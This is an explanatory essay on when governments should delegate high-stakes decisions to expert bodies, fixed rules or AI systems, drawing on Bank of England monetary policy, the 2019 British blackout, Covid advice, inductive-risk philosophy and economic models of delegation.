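# Delegating high-stakes public decisions to expert bodies and AI systems

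## What it means to delegate a public decision

Delegation in government means giving a body or system the power to make a decision that the giver could have made itself. Legislatures and ministers do this often, mostly with small matters such as issuing licences. But they also hand some large decisions to unelected people or to equipment that acts before anyone could object, while keeping others of similar weight, such as the rate of income tax. Three decisions from Britain show how different the arrangements can be.

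On 4 November 2026 the Monetary Policy Committee of the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, raised its main interest rate, Bank Rate, by a quarter of a percentage point to 4%. No minister had a vote in the decision. The committee split 8–1, and the dissenting member wanted 4.25%. Inflation had reached 3.5% in September against a target of 2%, according to the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), and the committee expected it to climb to around 5% by mid-2027.

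On 9 August 2019 lightning struck a power line in Cambridgeshire, and the grid lost at least 2,000 megawatts of generation almost at once. The frequency of the supply, which by law should not drop below 49.5 hertz, fell to 48.8. At that point relays, automatic switches that respond to a measured value, cut off more than a million customers so that the rest of the system could recover, without anyone deciding that afternoon which customers to disconnect. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) records that everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

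Ministers ordered a national lockdown against Covid-19 in March 2020. Scientists only advised them, although the phrase "following the science" came up so often in those months that the BBC later called it a mantra.

### The basic terms

The *principal* is the legislature, government or public on whose behalf someone decides. The *delegate* is whoever or whatever receives the power. Both are easy to identify for interest rates. Parliament is the principal, the Treasury (the finance ministry) acts for the government on some points, and the committee is the delegate. The power cut involved a longer chain. A technical code obliges the regional network companies to disconnect customers when the frequency falls too far. National Grid ESO, the grid's operator at the time, explained that the relays act on settings those companies fixed in advance. The public is the principal at the far end of that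 chain, though few people will have heard of the code.

A *mandate* is the written goal, powers and limits that the principal gives the delegate. The committee's mandate is in Part II of the *Bank of England Act 1998*. The Bank's first objective is to maintain price stability. Its second, subject to the first, is to support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. The Act leaves the definition of price stability to the Treasury, which must supply one at least once a year, so the committee does not choose its own target.

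*Discretion* means the choices that a mandate leaves to the delegate's own judgment. A 2% inflation target leaves many such choices. It does not fix how fast inflation must return to 2%, and the committee itself speaks only of the "medium term". In November 2026 its members could see that higher energy prices were raising household bills, but they had little evidence so far that these were feeding into wages and other prices. The mandate allowed both the quarter-point rate rise that eight members thought the existing price pressure justified and the half-point rise that one member preferred.

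*Insulation* is the protection of a delegate from political pressure. Common forms include fixed terms of office and limits on dismissal. The 1998 Act insulated the Bank in another way, by amending a 1946 law that let the Treasury give the Bank directions. Parliament added the words "except in relation to monetary policy".

An *override* is the principal's power to stop, reverse or replace a delegate's decision. The Treasury still has this power over interest rates. After consulting the Bank's Governor, it may direct monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require this. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. The Bank's statutory objectives do not apply while the order is in force, so the committee does not have to answer for a target while the Treasury directs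 policy.

### Four levels of delegation

Principals can hand over more or less of a decision. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

| Level | What the delegate does | If the principal does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Supplies facts, estimates or forecasts | Nothing happens | Scientists estimate how fast a virus is spreading |
| Recommend | Proposes a course of action | Nothing happens | Scientists advise a minister to order a lockdown |
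| Decide unless overridden | Makes the decision, subject to an override | The decision stands | The Monetary Policy Committee sets Bank Rate |
| Decide alone | Makes the decision with no usable override | The decision stands | Relays disconnect customers |

The biggest change is from the second level to the third, where the government has to act to stop a decision rather than to put it into effect. A minister can reject a recommendation by ignoring it, but a Treasury that dislikes an interest rate has to consult the Governor, make an order, publish its disagreement and win two votes in Parliament.

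The line between the third level and the fourth depends on time as much as on law. On 9 August 2019 the frequency was back to normal within five minutes of the lightning strike. Even a minister with the legal power to forbid the disconnection would have had no time to use it. Engineers reconnected the customers afterwards, but this did not change who had lost power.

Formally, the lockdown belongs at the second level. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* covers the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, refers to the "different choices" they made. One would expect such variation where advisers recommend and politicians still choose, although circumstances also differed among the four.

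An institution can have a different level of delegation for each decision. A central bank informs the public when it publishes a forecast, sets the interest rate subject to an override, and has no say in the final definition of its target. Calling the bank "independent" without naming the decision therefore omits most of the important information.

### Formal and real power

The four levels describe who has the right to decide, which may not be who decides in practice. If a minister signs every recommendation unread, the officials in effect decide alone, though formally they only recommend. They do so without the written mandate and published reasons that would probably have come with an open delegation.

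The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority, and they traced the gap between the two to information. In their model a principal and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until someone studies them. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. An uninformed principal accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since a blind choice could be much worse. She can expect *αB* from the proposal, where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the subordinate's favourite serves her too. Leaving out the cost of studying the projects, her expected benefit is

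*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose a minister has formal power over every decision but has time to master only one file in ten (*E* = 0.1), while the officials master eight in ten (*e* = 0.8). The minister's own choice then prevails in 10% of cases and the officials' choice in 72% (0.9 × 0.8). In the remaining 18%, nobody knows enough to act.

The right to overrule benefits such a minister only when both sides know the facts and want different things. If the officials held the formal power too, they would choose whenever they were informed, and the minister's knowledge would count only when they were not. The minister's expected benefit would then be *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*, which is *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B* less than the first expression. With *α* at 0.7, the right to overrule is worth 0.024*B*, about 4% of the 0.604*B* the minister can expect in total. A minister who wants more benefit from this right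 has to do more to become informed.

That calculation holds everyone's effort constant, and much of the paper is about why effort would change. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to study the problem, so giving away formal power increases initiative but reduces control. Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that move real power downwards while formal power stays where it was. These include overload, urgency, and having several superiors who must agree before they can intervene, as can happen when several ministries share oversight. Their model is stylised, was written mainly with companies in mind, and leaves out voters. But these conditions are common in government, and several of them tend to occur together in an emergency.

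Early in the pandemic, a mistake by the UK government's scientific advisers became policy, although the advisers had no power to decide anything. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said the scientists had been "wrong" to think that restrictions short of a lockdown could be tuned finely enough to produce a manageable wave of infection. The BBC reported that this was the plan until mid-March 2020. Blame still fell on those with the formal power to decide. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, a summary from November 2025, reports that all four governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat, partly because of misleading assurances from the health department, and that it was already too late by the time they first considered a mandatory lockdown.

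A committee can also have full legal power over interest rates but little real power, if its members expect to lose their posts after an unwelcome vote. This is the reason for insulating them from dismissal over how they vote.

### Three kinds of delegate

An *expert body* is a public institution whose members are chosen for their specialist knowledge rather than elected. One example is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, who heads the Treasury, appoints four of its members and must be satisfied that each has relevant knowledge or experience. The others are the Governor, deputy governors and senior staff of the Bank. Members deliberate and can disagree, and the Bank must publish minutes showing how each member voted.

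A *fixed rule* ties a set response to a set condition. The relays of August 2019 are a physical example, and a statute that raises pensions each year in line with prices is a legal one. A fixed rule leaves no discretion when it operates, because the people who wrote it made all the choices in advance. Any mistakes they made take effect just as reliably. One Scottish network company disconnected 22 megawatts of demand at 48.8 hertz because its equipment had the wrong setting. The code did not require it to disconnect any until 48.5 hertz.

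An *AI system* is a third kind of delegate, and it works from a decision rule that nobody wrote out. *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism* (König and Wenzelburger 2026, copyright 2020) contrasts older software that follows pre-programmed rules with software that learns its rules from data. To predict which borrowers will default, for example, people choose a set of past loans with known outcomes and a measure of how well a model predicts, and a learning algorithm then searches for the model that does best on that measure. The paper concludes that such systems can help to select the means to a goal that politicians have already set, but should not set the goal.

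By this definition, a benefits computer that applies a published formula is a fixed rule, whatever its supplier calls it. The label "AI" is a poor guide to the kind of system in use. *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) cites Jonathan Rystrom and colleagues' review of 91 highly cited papers, most of which did not specify the system they studied. Many real arrangements are also mixtures. For example, a committee may rely on a learned forecasting model, and engineers choose a relay's settings.

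### Why governments delegate, and why people object

Two reasons governments usually give for delegating are knowledge and speed. A specialist who follows wages, prices and energy markets full time is likely to judge inflation better than a minister with many other duties. When a power grid is failing, speed alone is reason enough to delegate, because a cabinet cannot meet in the seconds available.

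The third reason is to keep promises. A promise that was best when made may no longer be best to keep when the time comes, a problem economists call *time inconsistency*. For example, a government that has promised low inflation may prefer a boom just before an election, but a delegate who does not face election can keep the promise. The fourth reason is to keep out special interests, because a lobby that can threaten a politician's seat or campaign funds has less leverage over an insulated official.

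The usual objection to delegation is that it gives power to people who were not elected. Voters who dislike an interest rate, for example, cannot vote out the people who set it. *The BoE statutory monetary policy objectives*, the Bank of England's historical and legal account of its own mandate, mentions the familiar complaint about handing responsibility to "unelected technocrats".

The question has become more pressing in late 2026 because governments are starting to use AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. In September a working group of officials at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, described a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that act. A person sets the goal and boundaries for such a system but does not direct each step, according to the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*. The group's members, who wrote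 in their own names and not as official OECD policy, think that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. Parazzoli and Monge report that Ukraine's Diia.AI already carries out government services through a chat window, and Abu Dhabi and Estonia are building or deploying their own assistants. These systems handle services for individual citizens, a very different task from setting interest rates. But Parliament also gave the Monetary Policy Committee a goal with boundaries, and the safeguards around that committee, from the appointment procedure to the published votes, are designed for a delegate made up of people.

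Someone deciding whether to delegate a decision, or judging an existing delegation, can start by separating the questions of fact in the decision from the *contested political choices*, those on which people disagree about goals, rights or who should gain and lose. The next step is to test whether the decision can be delegated at all. Economic management, critical infrastructure and public health emergencies show how those tests turn out in practice. If the decision passes, the choice is between an expert body, a fixed rule and an AI system. The law then has to allow the delegation, and somebody has to write the mandate, test the system and maintain a working override. The last step is to judge whether the resulting decisions are legitimate.

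## Separating questions of fact from questions of value

A decision that looks like a single question usually contains several, and experts can answer only some of them. Before delegating the decision, a legislature or minister can separately list the options, the probability of each outcome, the weight each outcome deserves, who bears it, and whether it is reversible. A lockdown has all of these parts, but a small hypothetical case shows them more clearly. A water company finds signs of contamination in a reservoir and has to decide whether to close the supply.

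| Part of the decision | In the water example | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Close the supply, leave it open, or close it for a day and test | Engineers know what is feasible; the principal decides what is acceptable |
| Probability | A 12% chance of an outbreak of illness if the supply stays open | Toxicologists and other scientists |
| Weight | How bad the illness is compared with the cost of closing | The principal |
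| Who bears it | Closing harms businesses and households; the illness mainly harms infants and the old | Experts can estimate the effects; whose losses count for more is a distributional choice |
| Reversibility | The company can reopen the supply, but nobody can undo a death | Mostly experts; the principal decides how much extra caution to pay for |

Only the probability seems to be a question for experts alone. Engineers can say which options are feasible, for instance, but omitting tankers of clean water for the poorest districts from the list of options is already a political decision.

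### A threshold for closing the supply

Suppose that closing the supply costs *C*. Leaving it open leads, with probability *p*, to an illness that causes a loss *L*, and closing prevents the illness completely. The expected loss is then *C* with the supply closed and *pL* with it open, so closing pays when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

The ratio *C*/*L* is the *decision threshold*, the probability of harm above which the company should act. If closing the supply costs 10 million (*C*) and the illness would cost 200 million (*L*), the threshold is 5%. A forecast of 12% is well above that, so the company should close the supply. Leaving it open has an expected loss of 24 million, compared with the 10 million cost of closing.

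If someone else values avoiding the same illness at 50 million, the threshold rises to 20%, the expected loss from leaving the supply open falls to 6 million, and the same forecast supports doing nothing. The two people disagree about how much preventing the illness is worth, though they accept the same forecast, the same number of people who would fall ill and the same cost of closing. A better forecast would not resolve their disagreement.

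The formula makes their disagreement easier to settle. At a forecast of 12%, the two options are equally good if *L*, the value placed on avoiding the illness, is about 83 million (10 million divided by 0.12). A town council therefore only has to agree on whether *L* is more or less than 83 million, not on an exact figure.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) applied this method to skating on a frozen lake in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. For each option, the skater multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. Jeffrey also pointed out that a choice between two actions requires only ratios. The council could therefore say how many times worse the illness is than the closure, without assigning a monetary value to either. If the illness is twenty times worse, the threshold is 5%, and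 if it is five times worse, the threshold is 20%.

The threshold can also depend on who bears the cost. If the closure would fall mainly on households that cannot afford bottled water, the council might count its cost double. With the illness still counted as 200 million, the threshold then rises from 5% to 10%, just below the forecast.

Being able to reverse a decision can matter more than any of this. Suppose the 10 million closure lasts ten days and costs 1 million a day, a single day's drinking is enough to cause the illness, and a laboratory can establish within a day whether the water is safe. Closing for one day costs 1 million, plus a 12% chance of another 9 million if the test confirms the contamination, for an expected total of about 2.1 million. Leaving the supply open has an expected loss of 6 million even at the lower valuation of the illness. Both sides would therefore choose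 the one-day closure, even if they still disagreed about how to value the illness.

All this requires a probability that can be trusted. When nobody can supply one, a cautious alternative is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule Jeffrey takes from the statistician Abraham Wald. In the water example, this means closing the supply whenever *L* is greater than *C*, however unlikely the illness. Jeffrey thought the rule far too pessimistic as a general policy, but conceded that it sometimes makes sense and that nobody had explained when. Choosing between the two rules means deciding how much to give up for caution, so the choice belongs to the principal.

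### Can experts stay on their side of the line?

In the table, the experts supply the probabilities and the principal supplies the weights. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot keep to this division. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, anyone would want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

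The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. In the water example, a toxicologist who reports that the water is "safe" has compared the 12% with some threshold, perhaps without noticing. A council told only that the water is "safe" cannot know which threshold the toxicologist used.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis rather than accept or reject it. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is probably, but not certainly, free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inject a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inject a child. A single verdict on whether the batch is acceptable is bound to serve one of them badly, whereas reporting the probability lets each apply their own threshold.

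Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 12% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 12%, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey denied that scientists had to accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that the objection was weighty and that he had no satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (MacGillivray, 2019) offers the more practical answer that uncertainty about a probability can be included in the probability itself. A toxicologist who thinks the true chance of illness is equally likely to be 2% or 22% can report 12%. The council should also hear about the spread, because 2% is below both of its possible thresholds and 22% is above both.

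A harder problem for Jeffrey is the work that scientists do before they have any probability to report. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) takes its main example from a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Other pathologists later re-examined the same liver slides, first for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and then at the paper industry's request in 1990. Among 50 female rats on the middle dose, the original team had found tumours in 20, the 1980 review found them in 27, and the 1990 review found them in 9.

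Seven pathologists took part in the 1990 review and settled disputed slides by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards. A pathologist who classifies every borderline slide as healthy rather than cancerous makes weak regulation more likely and excessive regulation less likely. Any estimate of cancer risk that regulators receive from this study already includes those judgments.

The choice of model had even larger effects. Toxicologists disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose, below which it causes no cancer. Groups of 50 rats are too small to reveal a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate, so the data were compatible with both views. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

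MacGillivray answers that scientists do not have to pick one model. They can run several, vary the uncertain numbers, and feed all the results into a decision analysis with explicit values. He also asks what authority scientists have to weigh social consequences on everyone else's behalf. Official rules often specify which model or significance level to use anyway, though MacGillivray concedes that this moves the value judgment to the institution that wrote the rules. That seems a better place for it, because an institution can publish its rule and its reasons, and a legislature can change them, whereas a pathologist's tendency to read borderline slides one way may never be noticed.

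Running several models does not always work. Douglas's later chapter, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, gives the example of epidemiologists who take causes of death from death certificates. The certificates are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows quite how unreliable, so the epidemiologists can't carry the error through to the final estimate. Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* reaches a similar conclusion about advisers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For example, an adviser who reports a range of probabilities as "unlikely" makes a choice that the range does not determine.

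Some philosophers still argue that science should be free of social values. In *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) argue that using social values to set standards of evidence is no less arbitrary than using scientific ones, and that science controls its errors through methods that are reliable over the long run. Their argument is more convincing for a field that can wait for the next study than for a council that has to decide about its water today.

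Jeffrey's advice is good for the last step, where experts who can report a probability should do so and leave the threshold to whoever answers for the consequences. Douglas is right that values matter in the earlier steps, within the limits she sets. They matter there only when the uncertainty is real and scientists can foresee the harm from an error, and wanting a result to be true is never evidence for it.

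How much the earlier steps matter to a decision depends on the thresholds in dispute. If every defensible model puts the chance of illness between 8% and 15%, the choice of model doesn't affect the decision, because a council with a 5% threshold will close the supply and one with a 20% threshold will leave it open. If the models range from 2% to 22%, whoever picks the model can in effect make the decision under either threshold, so the toxicologists should show the council all the results.

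### Questions that science cannot answer

Sometimes experts cannot estimate the probability. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg coined the word *trans-science* for factual questions that sound scientific but that scientists cannot answer. His best-known example is the effect of very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that standard-setting bodies then accepted, would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Testing this directly would take about 8 billion mice for 95% confidence, or 195 million for 60%.

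Catastrophic reactor accidents raise the same difficulty. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of individual components to estimate, for example, one accident per reactor every ten million years. But they cannot prove that they have thought of every way a reactor might fail, and running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to test the estimate is impractical.

Weinberg also applied the term "trans-science" to other things, including the behaviour of individual people, which he thought too variable to predict, and choices about which research to fund, which are questions of value. This makes the category rather loose. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, proposed a distinction between questions that science can never answer and those it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters for delegation because a mandate can provide for a review when better evidence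 arrives, but waiting is useless if science can never answer the question.

Weinberg thought that a scientist's most important duty in such cases was to say where the science ends. He complained that neither side in the radiation dispute would admit that the question was unanswerable. An expert body or a model can nearly always produce a number when asked, so the principal needs to know whether that number rests on measurements or on judgment. Engineers eventually eased the dispute considerably by building reactors that emitted a hundredth of the permitted radiation or less. Like the one-day closure of the water supply, this was a new option that made the unanswered question matter less.

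### Tornado politics and abortion politics

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke contrasts "tornado politics" with "abortion politics" as a quick way to judge how much of a dispute the facts can settle. In David Pannell's version, *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007), people in a building learn that a tornado is approaching. They can go to the basement, which is fairly safe, or to a shelter, which is completely safe if they reach it before the storm. Everyone wants to survive, so a good forecast of the tornado's path and timing nearly settles the decision.

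When a community decides whether to allow abortion, medical facts have some bearing, but people's conclusions depend mostly on their moral and religious views, and each side picks the facts that help it. In the chapter *Science and decision-making*, Pielke writes that science can compel action only where people broadly agree on the outcome they want and there is little uncertainty about how to get it. He adds that such cases are rarely controversial.

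Most decisions that a government might delegate fall between the two. In the water example, everyone wants to avoid both illness and cost, just as everyone wants to avoid the tornado, but they disagree about how much cost to accept for a lower risk of illness. Pannell rightly concludes that science can resolve uncertainty but not conflicting values. Research can sometimes make the conflict irrelevant to the decision, though probably not on abortion. If new tests lowered the forecast from 12% to 3%, both sides would leave the water supply open, and if the tests raised it to 30%, both would close it. Refining the forecast to 11.8% would not change either side's position. Before commissioning another study, a minister can ask whether any plausible result would lead both sides to the same decision.

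### Value choices inside an objective function

An *objective function* is the quantity that developers build an AI system to maximise (or, if it measures losses, to minimise). It puts everything it includes on a single scale, so it contains an exchange rate between, say, illness and money, even if nobody discussed one.

Suppose the water company trains a model on past readings to label water "safe" or "unsafe", and the developer has it make as few mistakes as possible, an objective that seems free of values. This treats a false alarm and a missed contamination as equally bad, so the model should label water unsafe only when the probability of illness is above 50%. With a closure cost of 10 million, *C*/*L* equals 50% only if *L* is 20 million. The developer has therefore valued the illness at 20 million, far less than either side on the council would accept. At a forecast of 30%, both sides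 would close the supply, but the model would still label the water safe. Its accuracy score might not reveal this, because if one reading in a hundred comes from contaminated water, a model that labels every reading safe is right 99% of the time.

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that developers cannot avoid value judgments when they build models that sort cases into two classes, such as patients with and without cancer. The Prindle Institute explains in a commentary on the paper that the developer decides whether to weight all errors equally or differently. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, thinks some of the general arguments for this kind of conclusion are too quick, because much of the design of learning algorithms can be justified by sound prediction alone. But he agrees that building a working system involves social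 and ethical judgments.

Value judgments enter through the choice of what the model predicts, as well as through error costs. Developers often have to use a stand-in for what the principal cares about. A model that predicts hospital visits as a stand-in for illness will underestimate illness among people who rarely go to hospital. For some goals, there is nothing suitable to predict. A lender's records show which borrowers defaulted, but as König and Wenzelburger point out, politics has no comparable "ground truth" about which decisions were good.

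İbrahim Hatipoğlu's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* reports that an algorithm at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions flagged around 200,000 housing benefit claims for review, and that two-thirds of the high-risk referrals turned out to be legitimate. Data about fraud cannot settle whether it is fair to investigate two honest claimants for every incorrect claim, because that depends partly on what an investigation does to someone who lives on the benefit. Somebody chose the cut-off for flagging claims, but claimants see only what Hatipoğlu calls a technical result.

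A principal can uncover much of this without reading any code. The simplest step, which applies Jeffrey's advice to software, is to ask for the probability instead of the label and compare it with a threshold the principal has chosen. If the system must give a label, the principal can ask how heavily the objective function penalizes each kind of error and work out the exchange rate, as with the 20 million above. The developer can then retrain the model with different penalties, list the decisions that change, and count the errors separately for each affected group. None of this removes the judgments that went into the probability. Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* warns against looking for values only in a system's data and in the decisions people make with its output, because developers also make value-laden choices in the design.

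Some systems have no stated weights for different errors. Written instructions and several kinds of training shape how an AI agent that runs on a language model behaves, and perhaps nobody specified how it should weigh an illness against a closure. The principal can still test for the probability of illness at which the system recommends closing the supply. Testers give it the same case with different probabilities, such as 2%, 5% and 10%, and note where its recommendation changes from leaving the supply open to closing it. They then reword the case and repeat the test. If the recommendation changes at 5% in one wording and at 20% in another, the system has no stable threshold, and the principal will have to set one.

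## Tests for whether a decision can be delegated

Separating the factual questions in a decision from the value judgments does not settle whether to delegate it. Setting interest rates involves a value judgment about how quickly to bring inflation down, but Parliament delegated it. Elected politicians nearly everywhere still set income tax themselves, although it raises factual questions that economists know much about. Paul Tucker, who spent some thirty years at the Bank of England, has proposed tests for when a democracy can legitimately give power to people whom voters cannot remove. The economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini have tried to work out whether politicians or unelected officials would do the job better.

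### Tucker's criteria

Tucker's principles in *Unelected Power* (2018) are for agencies insulated from both ministers and the legislature. Their members control their own policy instruments, have secure jobs and do not depend on a yearly budget vote. Tucker thinks expertise alone cannot justify that much independence, because an expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to a minister who knows less about the subject.

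The full list has seven criteria, which a legislature should apply only after wide public debate. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the list from the book.

A decision can be delegated only if legislators can state the goal and outsiders can monitor whether it is met. Otherwise the delegate chooses the goal, and nobody can tell whether it has done its job. A 2% inflation target meets both conditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency, however, must set air pollution limits with an "adequate margin of safety", which leaves the agency to decide how much safety is adequate. Having several goals causes a similar problem. A book review in The American Interest describes the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which must extend home ownership, limit risk and protect the financial system. These goals conflict, and any choice between them benefits some people at others'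 expense. Legislators can avoid this by strictly ranking the goals, as the Bank of England Act does by putting price stability ahead of growth and employment.

The public's preferences about the goal must be reasonably stable, and the goal must concern a major social cost. Insulating a policy from politics makes it hard to change, which helps only if people are unlikely to want something different soon. In the Regulatory Review essay *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker observes that nobody seriously campaigns for volatile inflation or more financial crises, whereas the public is badly divided over environmental policy.

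There must also be a risk that politicians will break their promises. This is Tucker's main reason for letting experts decide rather than just advise, since an adviser cannot hold a minister to a promise that has become inconvenient. Money and Banking applies this test to two parts of the work of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. Politicians are little tempted to break a promise to make companies publish honest accounts, but they are strongly tempted to break one to restrain a boom in share prices, because voters and donors enjoy the boom while it lasts.

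But Tucker accepts that most of government has trouble keeping promises. If that were the only criterion, legislatures could hand almost everything to independent agencies, including tax policy, which the economist Alan Blinder once suggested delegating. Tucker therefore adds that the delegate must not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that shift political power. People who lose from such a choice should be able to vote out whoever made it. Taxes and social security fail this test. The test has to be limited to big distributional choices, because a ban on every distributional effect would rule out nearly all delegation. Interest rates, for example, also affect savers and borrowers differently.

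The other three criteria concern the conditions in which the agency works. Its instruments must be likely to work, and outside experts must be able to judge its performance. The legislature must be able to oversee both the agency and the policy it carries out. Society must hold the job in enough esteem that officials want to protect their reputations.

Money and Banking shows that even the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, meets the criteria only in part. Its work on inflation meets them fairly well, but its work on keeping banks resilient does worse because the law sets no numerical goal, much of the information about individual banks is confidential, and nobody can yet reliably predict the effects of its instruments. Tucker suggests that legislators could say how often they would tolerate a crisis like that of 2008.

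The American Interest calls the criteria demanding and "perhaps rarely satisfied", and treats them as a guide to good practice rather than a requirement for every agency. But Tucker argues that an agency that falls short needs a new mandate if a better statute could fix the problem, and should lose its independence if no statute could. The public also loses out when politicians keep a decision that would meet the criteria, because delegation could have brought better policy.

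### Ability, effort and the wish to look able

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini compare a senior official with an elected politician doing the same job. The official wants other people to think he is able, because that helps his career or reputation, while the politician wants to win the next election.

The outcome of the policy, *y*, depends on ability, effort and luck:

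*y* = *θ* + *a* + *ε*.

Here *θ* is the policymaker's ability, *a* is effort and *ε* is luck. Ability is normally distributed across people around a known average, with standard deviation *σ*<sub>θ</sub>, and luck is normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation *σ*<sub>ε</sub>. Society first chooses who gets the job. The policymaker then decides how hard to work, without knowing his own ability for this task, and everyone sees the outcome but not what produced it. Effort has a cost *C*(*a*), and each extra unit costs more than the last.

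People judge the official by taking the outcome, subtracting the effort they expected and attributing part of the remainder to ability. The more ability varies compared with luck, the larger that part is. An extra unit of effort therefore raises their opinion of him by *σ*<sub>θ</sub>²/(*σ*<sub>θ</sub>² + *σ*<sub>ε</sub>²), and he works until the marginal cost of effort, *C*′, equals this gain:

*C*′(*a*<sub>official</sub>) = *σ*<sub>θ</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>θ</sub>² + *σ*<sub>ε</sub>²).

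The politician only has to do as well as voters expect an average replacement to do, and gains nothing by doing better than that. An extra unit of effort is worth the amount by which it raises the chance of clearing this bar, which is the height of the normal curve at its centre:

*C*′(*a*<sub>politician</sub>) = 1 / √(2π(*σ*<sub>θ</sub>² + *σ*<sub>ε</sub>²)).

Both conditions set the value of office and the value of a reputation for ability at 1. Suppose that *C*(*a*) = *a*²/2 for effort *a*, so that *C*′(*a*) = *a*, and that luck has a standard deviation of 1.

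| Spread of ability (*σ*<sub>θ</sub>) | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The politician works harder than the official when almost anyone could do the job equally well, but the official works harder once the spread of ability passes about 0.7. When ability varies a lot, a good result is convincing evidence of talent, so the official gains more from producing one. People expect this effort and allow for it, so an official who slacked would look less able than he is. Meanwhile, the politician's chances of re-election depend so much on talent, which he cannot control, that extra work makes little difference to them. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials suit technical tasks on which people's abilities differ widely, and they stress that this holds even if officials are no more gifted than politicians.

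More luck reduces the effort of both politicians and officials, but the official's effort can fall below the politician's. In Alesina and Tabellini's formulas, if the spread of ability is 1 and the standard deviation of luck rises from 1 to 3, the politician's effort falls from 0.28 to 0.13 and the official's from 0.50 to 0.10. This is because an official whose results are mostly luck has little reputation to gain. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that more luck is no reason to prefer a politician, but these figures suggest that it can be. They also support Tucker's insistence on a goal that outsiders can monitor, for a reason unrelated to democracy.

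The model is less convincing on foreign policy, where the work is difficult and ability is hard to judge in advance, yet politicians nearly always keep control. It also doesn't carry over to a relay or an AI system, since neither has a career to protect. Any career incentive would have to act on the people who build and run them. Tucker's criterion about esteem is limited in the same way.

### Changing goals, losers and lobbies

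The assessment of whether to delegate foreign policy changes when a job involves several tasks. In the companion article, *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2008) favour politicians where the public may change its mind or people who lose from a policy need compensation, and officials where promises are hard to keep or a lobby has a lot at stake.

An earlier draft, Alesina and Tabellini (2005), *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, gives the reasoning about changing preferences. Suppose there are two tasks, and voters will turn out to care about only one of them. When the legislature writes the mandate, it thinks there is a 70% chance that voters will care about the first. It cannot write a mandate that changes with public opinion, so it tells the official to work on the first task, and there is a 30% chance that all the official's effort goes to the wrong one. A politician waits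 to see what voters want and works on that. The 2004 version, Alesina and Tabellini (2004), *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, gives the example of American views on foreign policy before and after 11 September 2001. Politicians can partly remedy the problem by revising the goal while the official chooses the means, as when the Treasury defines price stability each year.

Compensation is also hard to write into a mandate. A new highway may benefit a whole region but harm the people whose property lies in its path. In the model, an official told to build the best possible road works harder than a politician but pays the owners nothing, because compensation is not part of the goal. A politician who needs the owners' votes, or needs them not to block the project, negotiates a deal with them. But the politician works less hard because re-election now depends on doing two jobs well.

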